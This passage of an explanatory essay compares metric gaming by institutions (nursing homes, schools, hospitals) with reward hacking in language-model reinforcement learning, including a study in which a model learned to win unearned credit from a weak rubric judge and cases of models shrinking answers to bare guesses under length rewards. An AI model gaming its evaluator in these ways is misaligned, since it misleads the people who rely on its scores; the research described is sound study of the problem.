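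Outputs should therefore cluster near a cut-off only if the optimizer loses something by going further. Li and colleagues created such a case by giving the brevity point only to correct answers, so a model that guessed in nine tokens would usually earn nothing. The table shows the answer lengths under this rule, in tokens.

| Model | Limit | Length, correctness alone | Length, brevity point for correct answers only | Share of those answers under the limit |
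|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 328 | 220 | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 | 310 | 175 | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 504 | 189 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 379 | 139 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 512 | – | 250–290 | 80–84% |

None of these models cut its answers down to a bare guess, and four of the five averaged fairly close to the length limit. But an average near the limit is weak evidence of crowding at the limit, for the same reason as in Medicare. Qwen3-4B wrote 29% of its answers at 200 tokens or more, so the rest can't have averaged more than about 165 tokens. Qwen3-30B typically used only about half its allowance. The models may leave a margin because they can't control their length exactly, like a hospital that allows for bad luck, or many of the problems may not need longer answers.

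Even when rewards are simply added together, a model's behavior seems to depend on how much reward honest attempts receive. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of its training problems before reinforcement learning, and it learned to reason within its 128-token limit. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started at 50% and collapsed to bare answers of six to eight tokens. These starting rates are too close to be the whole explanation, and Li and colleagues also found that the outcome for each Llama model varied with how the rewards were combined.

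Crowding is much clearer when a model loses reward on both sides of a target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) developed a method called L1 that puts a target length in the prompt and deducts points for every token of difference. The developers of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained on computers spread around the world, adopted the same idea:

reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

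The researchers told the model to think for a stated number of tokens, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000, and chose α to set the penalty for each token above or below that target. A nine-token guess gets a large penalty because it misses the target by nearly the full amount.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on four sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the average answer length ranged from 3,019 tokens on the easiest set to 8,140 on the hardest. After training with the two-sided version of L1, it ranged only from 3,734 to 4,138. On the easiest set, answers grew by 715 tokens while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.6%. The model was apparently padding easy answers and shortening hard ones to reach roughly the same length on everything. We would expect this behaviour from the ambulance services, and it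 appeared in the model once overshooting was penalised.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Cut-offs also affect which cases an optimizer works on. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago public schools after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. The school district introduced one in 1996, and the other, the federal No Child Left Behind Act, took effect there in 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils with similar starting scores.

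Both reforms brought marked gains in reading and mathematics for pupils in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils did not gain. A school earned nothing when a pupil far below the standard improved but still fell well short of it, just as the ministry's fourth hospital earned nothing for going from 10 points to 30.

The results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the standard. The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and who gained changed with it, which shouldn't have happened if the weakest pupils were simply harder to teach. The study measures test scores rather than how teachers spent their time, so the shift in attention is an inference. Unlike the corrected ambulance times, the gains in the middle were real for the pupils who made them. The harm was to the pupils who were left out.

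Similarly, a policy trained with GRPO on correctness learns nothing from prompts that it always or never solves. The table compares a pupil and a prompt with the same chance of success, assuming that chance variation in the pupil's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points and that GRPO uses groups of eight answers.

| Current chance of success | Rise in a pupil's chance of passing from one more point of ability | Share of a prompt's groups that contain both right and wrong answers |
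|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 8% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 57% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3.5 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 8% |

Both columns peak in the middle and fall at the ends, but this is only an analogy. The Chicago teachers presumably knew which pupils were close to passing and chose to help them. GRPO involves no such choice, because it works only by comparing answers, and on some prompts the answers all score the same.

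The consequences for the neglected cases also differ. A weak pupil gains little from a classmate's extra lessons, whereas all prompts train the same policy. A method of reasoning that the policy learns on moderately hard problems may help it solve some harder ones, which then provide a training signal of their own. GRPO also reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is rare, and engineers can sample more answers per prompt to find more of the rare right ones.

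Teachers in Chicago mostly failed to help the weakest pupils. A composite reward can do further harm, because its auxiliary rewards still train the model to be brief or well formatted on prompts that it never solves. If those habits spread to other prompts, the model can get worse at ones it used to get right.

### Sloped rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward every improvement in proportion to its size. If the ministry paid £250,000 for each composite point instead of £1 million for each star, all four hospitals would profit from every point they added, because a point costs them £200,000. The hospital with 10 points would then have as much reason to improve as Burford.

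The ministry would also have to pay Ashby £15.6 million instead of £3 million, mostly for points Ashby already had. The ministry could deduct a fixed sum from every hospital's payment without weakening the incentive, though a hospital with few points might then owe the ministry money. GRPO avoids this problem because it already subtracts the group's mean from every reward.

Replacing the cut-off with a slope reduces the gain from a small falsification. Suppose an ambulance call earns one point if the response takes under eight minutes. Recording 7 minutes 55 seconds instead of 8 minutes 5 gains the whole point. If the credit instead falls steadily from one point at four minutes to zero at twelve, the same lie gains about 0.02 points. However, an ambulance service could then gain a little by recording almost every response as ten seconds faster than it was, and the records would no longer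 have a spike at eight minutes for the regulator to notice.

For language models, the simplest slope charges for every token. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried one that multiplies a price by the following cost:

cost = (length − budget) ÷ budget

An answer under the budget has a negative penalty, so the model gets a higher reward by making it even shorter. The policy moved towards extremely short answers, and training could become unstable. The slope removed the jump but kept the incentive to shorten answers to nine tokens, and it added a reward for doing so.

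The LACONIC method applies no length penalty to answers within the token budget. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the average answer is over the budget and lowering it, eventually to zero, when the average is under. Once the weight reaches zero, the model trains on correctness alone until its answers grow too long again. Because the budget applies to the average, the model can use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

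LACONIC also limits the price so that a short wrong answer never scores above a long correct one:

highest price = budget ÷ (maximum length − budget)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the largest penalty is 1. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens receives this penalty, which reduces its reward from one point to zero. The results are averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model across the four sets of problems.

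| Training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO on correctness | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1, penalty on both sides of the target | 44.6% | 3,904 |
| L1, penalty only for going over | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC halved the length of the answers and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. GRPO also shortened them by a third, although it rewarded only correctness. Training cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, and an answer that stops before its conclusion counts as wrong, so the length limit acted as a threshold of its own. The results were less favourable for a second model of the same size. LACONIC shortened its answers by 71%, but its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%, about the same as with GRPO on correctness alone.

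The table also shows that a slope can be steep enough to act almost like a cut-off. The one-sided version of L1 gives credit for length only to correct answers. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which reuses L1's settings, each token changes the reward by 0.01 near the limit, so a correct answer goes from full credit to none within 100 tokens. Typical answers run to thousands of tokens. The two-sided version subtracts only 0.0003 per token, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3 points.

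*HMPO* (2026) uses a curve instead of a straight line. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer that is shorter than the budget earns

the smaller of 1 and cos(π × length ÷ (2 × budget)) + λ

where λ is a constant that the designer chooses. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, a correct answer of 400 tokens earns the full point, one of 700 earns 0.65 and one of 999 earns 0.20. The curve is flat for short answers, so the model has no reason to shrink from 400 tokens to nine. But at 1,000 tokens the reward drops from 0.20 to zero, and a correct answer that runs over the budget earns no more than a wrong one. *HMPO* adapts the budget during training, which should reduce the harm, but a problem whose correct solutions all exceed it would again give no signal.

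With any slope, the designer must also decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth. At 0.0003 per token, a correct answer is worth 3,333 tokens of deviation. If the number of tokens is too low, the model will sacrifice correct answers, and if it is too high, the answers will stay long. Designers may also care more about errors in one direction, so *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalizes an answer more for exceeding its budget than for falling short by the same amount. It trains the model on a series of shrinking budgets and then on a mixture of all of them, so that the model can still use a large one.

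GRPO can undo even a well-chosen length-penalty rate. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the group's spread in reward cancels the size of the rate, just as it cancels a small weight on brevity. LACONIC avoids this only when the rate reaches exactly zero or every answer fits within the budget. A two-sided penalty has the same flaw, but it pushes wrong answers towards the target length instead of towards nine tokens, which leaves the model room to find a right answer.

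## The sub-score that is checked least

Raters rarely check every sub-score equally well. A health ministry might take deaths from a public register but rely on each hospital to report its own waiting times. An unchecked point adds as much to the composite score as a checked one, so exaggeration tends to collect in the sub-score with the weakest check. English ambulance services, for example, could record a nine-minute response as eight minutes because they kept the records themselves.

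### The price of a false record

Burford still needs 2.5 composite points for its second star, which brings in £1 million a year. It could earn them by spending £0.5 million on better care. It could also get them by taking six minutes off its recorded average wait or by adding 0.2 percentage points to its recorded survival rate.

Suppose the ministry compares every hospital's deaths with the national register, so it always catches a false survival rate, but audits waiting times at only one hospital in twenty. A hospital caught reporting a false figure keeps its star for the year and pays a £2 million fine.

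| How Burford gets its 2.5 points | Expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Better care | £0.5 million | £0.5 million |
| False survival rate | £2 million | −£1 million |
| False waiting time | £0.1 million | £0.9 million |

Reporting a false waiting time is the most profitable choice until the ministry audits at least one hospital in four. Stricter checks on survival would make no difference, because Burford has no reason to lie about survival when it can lie about waiting.

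Errors can collect in the least-checked sub-score even if nobody lies. Burford's managers have a reason to look for a clerk's mistake that makes the average wait look longer, but they may never notice one that makes it look shorter.

### Nursing homes that graded themselves

CMS, the agency that rates Medicare's private insurers, has also rated American nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains how CMS combined three sub-scores. A home started with the stars that inspectors gave it after a visit. The other two sub-scores were for staffing and for quality measures, such as how many residents have serious falls. The home gained a star for each of these two that earned five stars and lost a star for each that earned only one. The inspectors were independent, but homes reported their own staffing and quality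 measures.

Self-reported grades could change a home's overall rating substantially. One home in the study went from one overall star in May 2009 to four in July. A new inspection added one star. The other two came from the home raising its self-reported grades for staffing and quality from one star to two each, which ended both deductions.

Over the next few years the self-reported grades rose and the inspection grades did not.

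| Share of homes | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five stars for quality measures | about 40% | 60% |
| One star for quality measures | about 20% | under 10% |
| Four or five stars overall | 35% | 55% |

The flat inspection grades are weaker evidence than they look, because CMS grades inspections on a curve. According to its technical guide, the best tenth of homes in each state get five stars and the worst fifth get one, so the distribution could hardly have changed even if every home had improved. Finding out whether the gains were real required comparing individual homes, which Han and colleagues did for 1,219 homes in California.

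These homes had a good financial reason to want more stars. Homes with three stars made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, compared with $16.88 for homes with five. For a home with 100 residents, the difference is about $235,000 a year, although good homes may be more profitable for reasons unrelated to their stars. Homes with more money to gain were also more likely to gain stars from their own reports. Part of that pattern results from how the potential gain is calculated, because a home with five inspection stars has no more money to gain and can't add any stars.

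The correlation between homes' self-reported grades and their inspection grades was only about 0.2 in the same year. It was −0.094 with the following year's inspection, so homes that reported doing well did no better at the next visit. Inspectors should have noticed if these homes had really hired more nurses and improved their care.

Han and colleagues then used complaints about the homes as a third measure. Among homes with the same overall rating, the number of complaints varied with how many stars came from inspectors. Among homes with the same inspection grade, extra stars from self-reporting made no significant difference to complaints, except among homes with four inspection stars. This test somewhat favours the inspectors, because some of the complaints also counted towards the inspection grade.

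Finally, Han and colleagues estimated how many homes had inflated their ratings, treating each home in each year as a separate record. They classed 1,345 records as honest because complaints were below the median for similar homes and the rating hadn't risen after self-reporting. From these they worked out the highest rating that a home's size, ownership and other characteristics could explain. Of the remaining 3,033 records, 184 (about 6%) had a rating higher than that.

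As a share of all records, the figure is 4%. It also depends on the method. Using a 90% confidence interval instead of a 95% one doubles the number of likely inflators to 379. Because the "honest" group excludes every home that gained a star, the model may have flagged some homes that gained theirs fairly. The weak correlations are better evidence that the self-reported grades were unreliable than the 6% is of how many homes cheated.

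### Falls that never reached the record

Hospital bills give a more direct check, because nursing homes don't control the record created when a hospital treats a resident for a broken hip. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG, 2025), covers falls that put residents enrolled in Medicare in hospital. Homes must record these falls in their assessments of each resident. Slides published by LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing home residents, give the total as 42,236 falls, so the unreported 43 percent comes to about 18,000.

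Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that the inspector general examined. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate might therefore have picked one that kept poor records.

For-profit homes left out 45% of the falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government homes 33%. The difference fits a financial motive, but government homes had the least to gain and still left out a third, so carelessness probably explains much of the problem.

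Sanghavi and Chen, in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, had found similar gaps in data from 2011 to 2017. They matched hospital bills with the assessments that homes completed when residents left for hospital. The homes had reported 60% of 98,669 serious falls. The table compares homes that reported fewer than half of their falls with those that reported at least 80%.

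| | Fewer than half | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Homes that reported their falls scored higher on inspections and staffing but lower on quality, the sub-score that depended on their reports. The differences were small, and these homes still scored higher overall because the inspection grade counts most.

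Sanghavi and Chen also found that homes had reported 68% of severe bedsores. Homes with more White residents reported a larger share of their falls but a smaller share of their bedsores. This counts against deliberate concealment as the main cause, because if managers were hiding bad news as a matter of policy, homes that left out falls should also have left out bedsores. Missing falls still raise a home's score, whatever the cause.

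CMS has begun to add hospital data to these measures. CMS's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025) sets out a new way of counting falls, which raises the average share of residents with a serious fall from 3.67% to 9.36%. Some of this increase comes from a broader definition of a serious injury, but most comes from falls that CMS could identify only from hospital records. Under the new method, the share of homes with no serious falls drops from 11.6% to 1.5%.

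The new count is more consistent than the old one when CMS splits a home's residents into two random halves and compares them. It still isn't a clear measure of good care. CMS expected homes with more nursing staff to have fewer serious falls, but they had slightly more, with a correlation of 0.15.

*CMS Releases Technical Specification for Updated SNF QRP Falls with Major Injury*, a notice from the industry's trade association, AHCA/NCAL, says the falls measure in the star ratings isn't changing for now. The inspector general recommended making the fall data complete and accurate, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

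CMS moved faster on antipsychotic drugs, which can sedate residents and increase their risk of death. *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced that, starting in January 2026, the star ratings would include antipsychotic prescriptions from insurance claims. The change raises the measured national share of long-stay residents on these drugs from 14.64% to 16.98%. CMS also uses claims to check schizophrenia diagnoses, because homes had overreported them and they exempt residents from the count.

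### Payroll records replace self-reports

The biggest change was to staffing grades, which CMS began calculating from daily payroll records in April 2018. Before then, homes reported their staffing about once a year, for the two weeks before an inspection. Nobody verified the figures, and a home that guessed when inspectors were coming could bring in extra staff.

KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that Harvard and Vanderbilt researchers also found 70% of homes had reported more staff than their payrolls showed, and that the gap was largest at for-profit homes.

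CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. A home that brought in extra staff for those two weeks would also show a drop without having reported anything false. But families had used the old figures to judge ordinary staffing, which the figures overstated in either case.

Many homes kept their stars even though their staffing figures fell, because CMS graded homes relative to each other. If every home's figure had dropped by 12%, the rankings would not have changed. Payroll records lower a home's grade only if the home had exaggerated its staffing more than its competitors had, or if its figure falls below a fixed minimum set by CMS.

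CMS did set one in July 2018. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* reports that 1,387 homes, or one in eleven, dropped to one star for staffing because they had gone seven or more days in three months without a registered nurse or had failed to supply usable records. About half also lost stars in their overall rating, but 79 still had five stars overall because their other sub-scores made up for the loss.

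The penalty may have worked. The number of homes reporting at least four days in a quarter without a registered nurse fell from 1,491 in spring 2018 to 845 in early 2019, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021). Either more nurses were coming to work or homes had got better at recording them.

CMS also audits the payroll data. It completed about 1,560 audits in that year, equal to a tenth of all homes, and found significant errors in 10% to 19% of each quarter's audits. An error counted as significant if it changed a home's staffing by about 4% or more. CMS chose which homes to audit, so the rate among all homes may be lower. The most common mistake involved meal breaks, which suggests that many of the remaining errors are clerical. CMS didn't audit the physical therapist hours it published on the same website, so the inspector general couldn't tell whether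 those hours were accurate.

Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that homes with more staff on their payrolls had better inspection grades. We would expect this from an accurate measure, but the old self-reported staffing grades also rose slightly with inspection grades, so the finding is only weak evidence that the payroll data are accurate.

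### Inspections have the same problem for a few days

Payroll records also show what homes do while inspectors are in the building. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, compared each home's staffing around an inspection with its usual staffing for the same month and day of the week. On the busiest day, nurses worked about 10 extra hours in total and nursing assistants about 7. Homes admitted 9% fewer patients and discharged 4% more patients who came back within two weeks. Staffing and admissions returned to normal immediately after the inspectors left.

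Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but Chen and Dillender cite anecdotal reports that homes sometimes know when to expect one. Whether or not they do, inspectors see a home that is better staffed than usual.

Even so, inspection grades contain useful information. To test them, Chen and Dillender looked at whether patients lived closer to a home with an above-average or a below-average grade. Distance affects which home patients choose but shouldn't otherwise affect how ill they are. Across 5.6 million stays, choosing a highly graded home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The grades predicted survival better among homes that added fewer staff during inspections.

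A home that wants to impress inspectors has to pay nurses for several days, whereas leaving a fall off a form costs nothing. Homes also tend to make a similar extra effort, so it distorts their ranking less than their absolute grades. But inspection grades explain only about a tenth of the variation in how homes affect their patients' survival.

### Columbia's class sizes

Universities also supply much of the data for their own rankings. In 2021 *US News* ranked Columbia University joint second in the country. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, checked the figures Columbia had submitted against its public records, such as its class directory. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. After Thaddeus published the comparison in 2022, the university corrected the figure to 57%. It supplied no data for the next ranking, and *US News*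 used other sources to place it 18th. Some of that fall may be due to the substitute data rather than the corrections.

*US News* also surveyed academics about each other's universities, and Columbia couldn't edit their answers. The errors Thaddeus found were in figures Columbia compiled itself.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

A language model in training can learn to write answers that the judge scores too generously, and it has more opportunities to do this when the judge is careless. It can't falsify its scores, because it doesn't report them itself.

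In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of the judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the answer. The reward was the weight of the criteria that the judge marked as met, divided by the total weight, so it was a composite score with each criterion as a sub-score.

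They trained the model with GRPO four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each of two fields. Only the judge differed between runs in the same field. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of three more capable models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the answers again, but its grades were not used in training.

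Mahmoud and colleagues checked for gaming every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier, and asked how many the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If an answer gains credit for criteria worth 10 points, and every panel member rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the rate is likely an underestimate.

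| Judge and field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's marks rose much less and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the answers hadn't done. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's marks rose together.

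The weak judge would have looked acceptable in an ordinary accuracy test. Before training, only 10.3% of its medical verdicts gave credit that the panel refused. The much higher exploitation rates come partly from how the measure works. A judge that makes random mistakes will often change its verdict on borderline criteria, which are overrepresented among the newly credited ones. This could explain why the rate began at 39%, but not why it rose to 65%. The rise suggests that the model was learning to write the kinds of answers the judge got wrong.

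Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of judging error

To find out what had fooled the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had a language model describe each mistake. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size.

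Suppose a patient asks about a new blood-pressure drug, and one criterion requires the answer to warn about dizziness and advise standing up slowly. An answer that mentions dizziness but omits the advice meets only half of the criterion, yet the judge may give it full credit. Such partial matches made up 36% of the cases.

In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. For example, if the rubric asks for a warning not to stop the drug suddenly, "take it every day" might seem to imply one, but it doesn't give the patient that warning.

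The other 29% were overly loose matches. For example, a criterion might require a particular drug interaction, while the answer only mentions that drugs can interact. That answer is on topic, but the patient wouldn't learn from it what to avoid.

The judge already had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if every part was met, so repeating the rule more firmly may not help much. Splitting a two-part criterion in two should prevent many of the partial matches, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

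The weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model made more of the same mistakes and apparently never switched to a new trick. This fits the earlier expectation that a policy would learn crude tricks that turn up by chance, since incomplete or vague answers are easy to write by accident.

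### Stopping before the answers get worse

An outside test showed that training with the weak judge had harmed the model as well as inflating its score. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last check, when it reached 0.316.

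A developer who stopped the weak run at step 200 would have kept the better model. But the training reward gave no reason to stop, because it kept rising until the end, or very nearly the end, of every run. The panel's marks showed when to stop, but getting them required three of the most capable models available to mark every answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric for a question and had it write ten answers. They then calculated how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

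gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. If the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about a quarter less likely without the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns to meet rubrics without seeing them, but it should stop shrinking if the model is only learning to get high scores from the judge.

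In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's marks, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It stopped improving partway through training with the weak judge and improved until the end with the strong judge. Each time, its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. This is useful but imprecise, because the peak on HealthBench came after only 200 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the signal may be less dependable than these results suggest.

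Regulators can't ask a nursing home how it would behave if it knew the rules better. The closest they can come is to watch for a sub-score that keeps rising while independent measures stay flat, as Han and colleagues did with the star ratings.

### What better checking achieved

The experiment with two judges gives clearer evidence than the change to payroll records. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge, so we can be fairly confident that the better judge prevented most of the false credit. CMS changed the source of the data, the period it covered and the rules for counting hours at once. The staffing figures fell after the switch to payroll records, but we don't know how much of the earlier excess was false.

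The nursing home record suggests, more specifically, that a model trained on several rewards will gain most from the one with the weakest check. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, because they used one judge for every criterion in a run. The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues comes closer. Their readability measure gave high scores to text in the wrong language, and the model raised its readability score while its translations became less accurate. Readability scores also varied more than accuracy scores, which gave them extra influence under GRPO, so the faulty measure doesn't fully explain the result.

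GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so a judge that scores all of them too high does less harm than one that scores only the vague ones too high. This is a reason to test judges on pairs of answers to the same question, as well as on overall accuracy.

Even with the strong judge, 15% to 21% of new medical credit was unearned, and the judge could not assess qualities that the rubrics left out. The nursing home ratings still depend partly on homes' own reports. According to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*, CMS responds to rising quality scores by raising the score needed for each star by half of the average improvement. This limits inflation, but it does not distinguish better care from better-looking records.

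Weak checks survive largely because strong ones are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the strong judge costs substantially more to run, which helps explain why developers still use weak ones. Inspectors are expensive too, and Congress hasn't raised the budget for nursing home inspections since 2015. In July 2026, CMS (2026) announced shorter inspections with fewer inspectors for about 12% of homes, starting that September. To qualify, a home needs a clean recent inspection record and five stars overall. Some of those stars can come from quality measures that the home reports itself, so a good score on the part CMS checks least can now help a home get a lighter inspection, the strictest check CMS does.

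## Goals and cases the score leaves out

A stronger check protects only what the score includes. A goal with no sub-score does not affect the total, however well or badly the optimizer meets it. Optimizers can also raise a sub-score by not counting the cases they handle badly.

### The eye clinic

In the early 2000s, English hospitals had a target for how long new patients could wait to see a specialist, but no target for follow-up appointments. The eye clinic at one major hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Bevan and Hood, citing a parliamentary committee's 2003 report, say that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. That number comes from the hospital's incident forms and is probably too low.

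An audit of the clinic's waiting times would not have exposed the problem, because the clinic had met its target with real appointments. It had taken those appointments from patients whose waits were not scored.

The star ratings used to enforce such targets also left out most aspects of clinical quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

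### Care that earned family doctors no points

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) shows what happens to unscored work across a whole country. Since April 2004 it has paid British family doctors for meeting indicators such as recording patients' blood pressure or checking the feet of people with diabetes. It began with more than 150 indicators, and payments for them made up 20–25% of a practice's income.

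In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues followed 23 activities that earned points and 19 that didn't. In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (2025), Ho, Mercer and colleagues combined those results with later studies. They compared the share of patients who received each kind of care with the share that earlier trends predicted. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

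| Kind of care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Began to earn points | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never earned points | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Stopped earning points | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Doran and colleagues found that care that never earned points improved substantially in every activity between 2001 and 2007, but fell slightly behind its earlier trend. The shortfall was mostly in simple checks, which were 4.3 percentage points below trend, while unpaid treatments were only 0.2 percentage points below. Simple checks may have fallen further behind because they compete with paid checks for the same few minutes of a consultation.

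Some unscored care may have improved. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which paying doctors to advise one group of patients about smoking was associated with more advice for other groups too. But patients reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently after the QOF began, and many practice staff thought they were giving less attention to patients' own concerns.

The last row of the table looks much worse partly because doctors had less reason to record what they did once the payments stopped. Recorded performance on complex tasks, such as screening the feet of people with diabetes, fell 46 points below trend within three years, and nobody knows how much of that drop came from patients no longer receiving the care.

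### How bad an incomplete score can get

Doctors' unscored care declined by about two points, whereas the eye clinic let patients go blind. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving a goal out of the score must lead to a bad outcome.

In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, and the score rises with every attribute it covers. Resources are limited, so once they run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine raises the score to its maximum or, if there is no maximum, keeps raising it without limit.

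Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

Suppose the eye clinic's figures for new patients and follow-ups both start at zero, and a point on either is worth the same to patients. Raising the new-patient figure by x points lowers the follow-up figure by x² ÷ 10, because the clinic cancels its least urgent follow-ups first.

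| New patients (scored) | Follow-ups (not scored) | Total value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 20 | −40 | −20 |
| 30 | −90 | −60 |

The first five points do more good than harm, but a clinic scored only on new patients continues past them until follow-ups reach their floor. With a floor of −2.5, patients end up better off than when they started. With a floor of −40 they lose 20 points of value, and with a floor of −90 they lose 60.

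The second theorem generalizes this. The machine will eventually push the person below any chosen level of value, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one attribute missing from the score must be able to fall low enough. Second, going far enough in any direction must be either impossible or worse for the person than the chosen level. The second condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or costs more, than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the second condition fails, a machine can maximize some incomplete score without necessarily pushing the person below that level.

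They illustrate the result with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but score only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started.

The theorems describe the result of complete optimization, and family doctors never optimized that fully. They had professional standards to meet and patients to care for, and only part of their income depended on points. The eye clinic was closer to the theorems' conditions, because it could take every slot it gave a new patient directly from a follow-up appointment.

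Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave everything outside the score unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. The second is to keep rewriting the score to cover whatever matters most at the time. In their model, this works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

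### Removing cases from the count

The QOF allowed practices to exempt patients from an indicator. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* gives the examples of patients who already take the highest dose they can tolerate, are terminally ill, or miss an appointment after three invitations. Without exemptions, a practice could lose money for respecting a patient's refusal or for not prescribing a drug that would do harm.

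Exemptions also let a practice gain points without treating anyone. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and controls it in 70 of them. If it exempts ten of the other 30, its control rate rises from 70% to 78% (70 of 90).

Practices could exempt as many patients as they liked, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes the inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness. Still, most practices seem to have used exemptions sparingly. According to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, the median rate after the first year was below 6%, and practices with unusually high or low rates had to have their data verified. Even if every exemption were unjustified, a 6% rate could raise the example practice's figure only from 70% to 74.5%. Rates were higher for some indicators. *Incentive payments are not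 related to expected health gain* reports that doctors exempted 13% of patients from the flu vaccination count in 2005.

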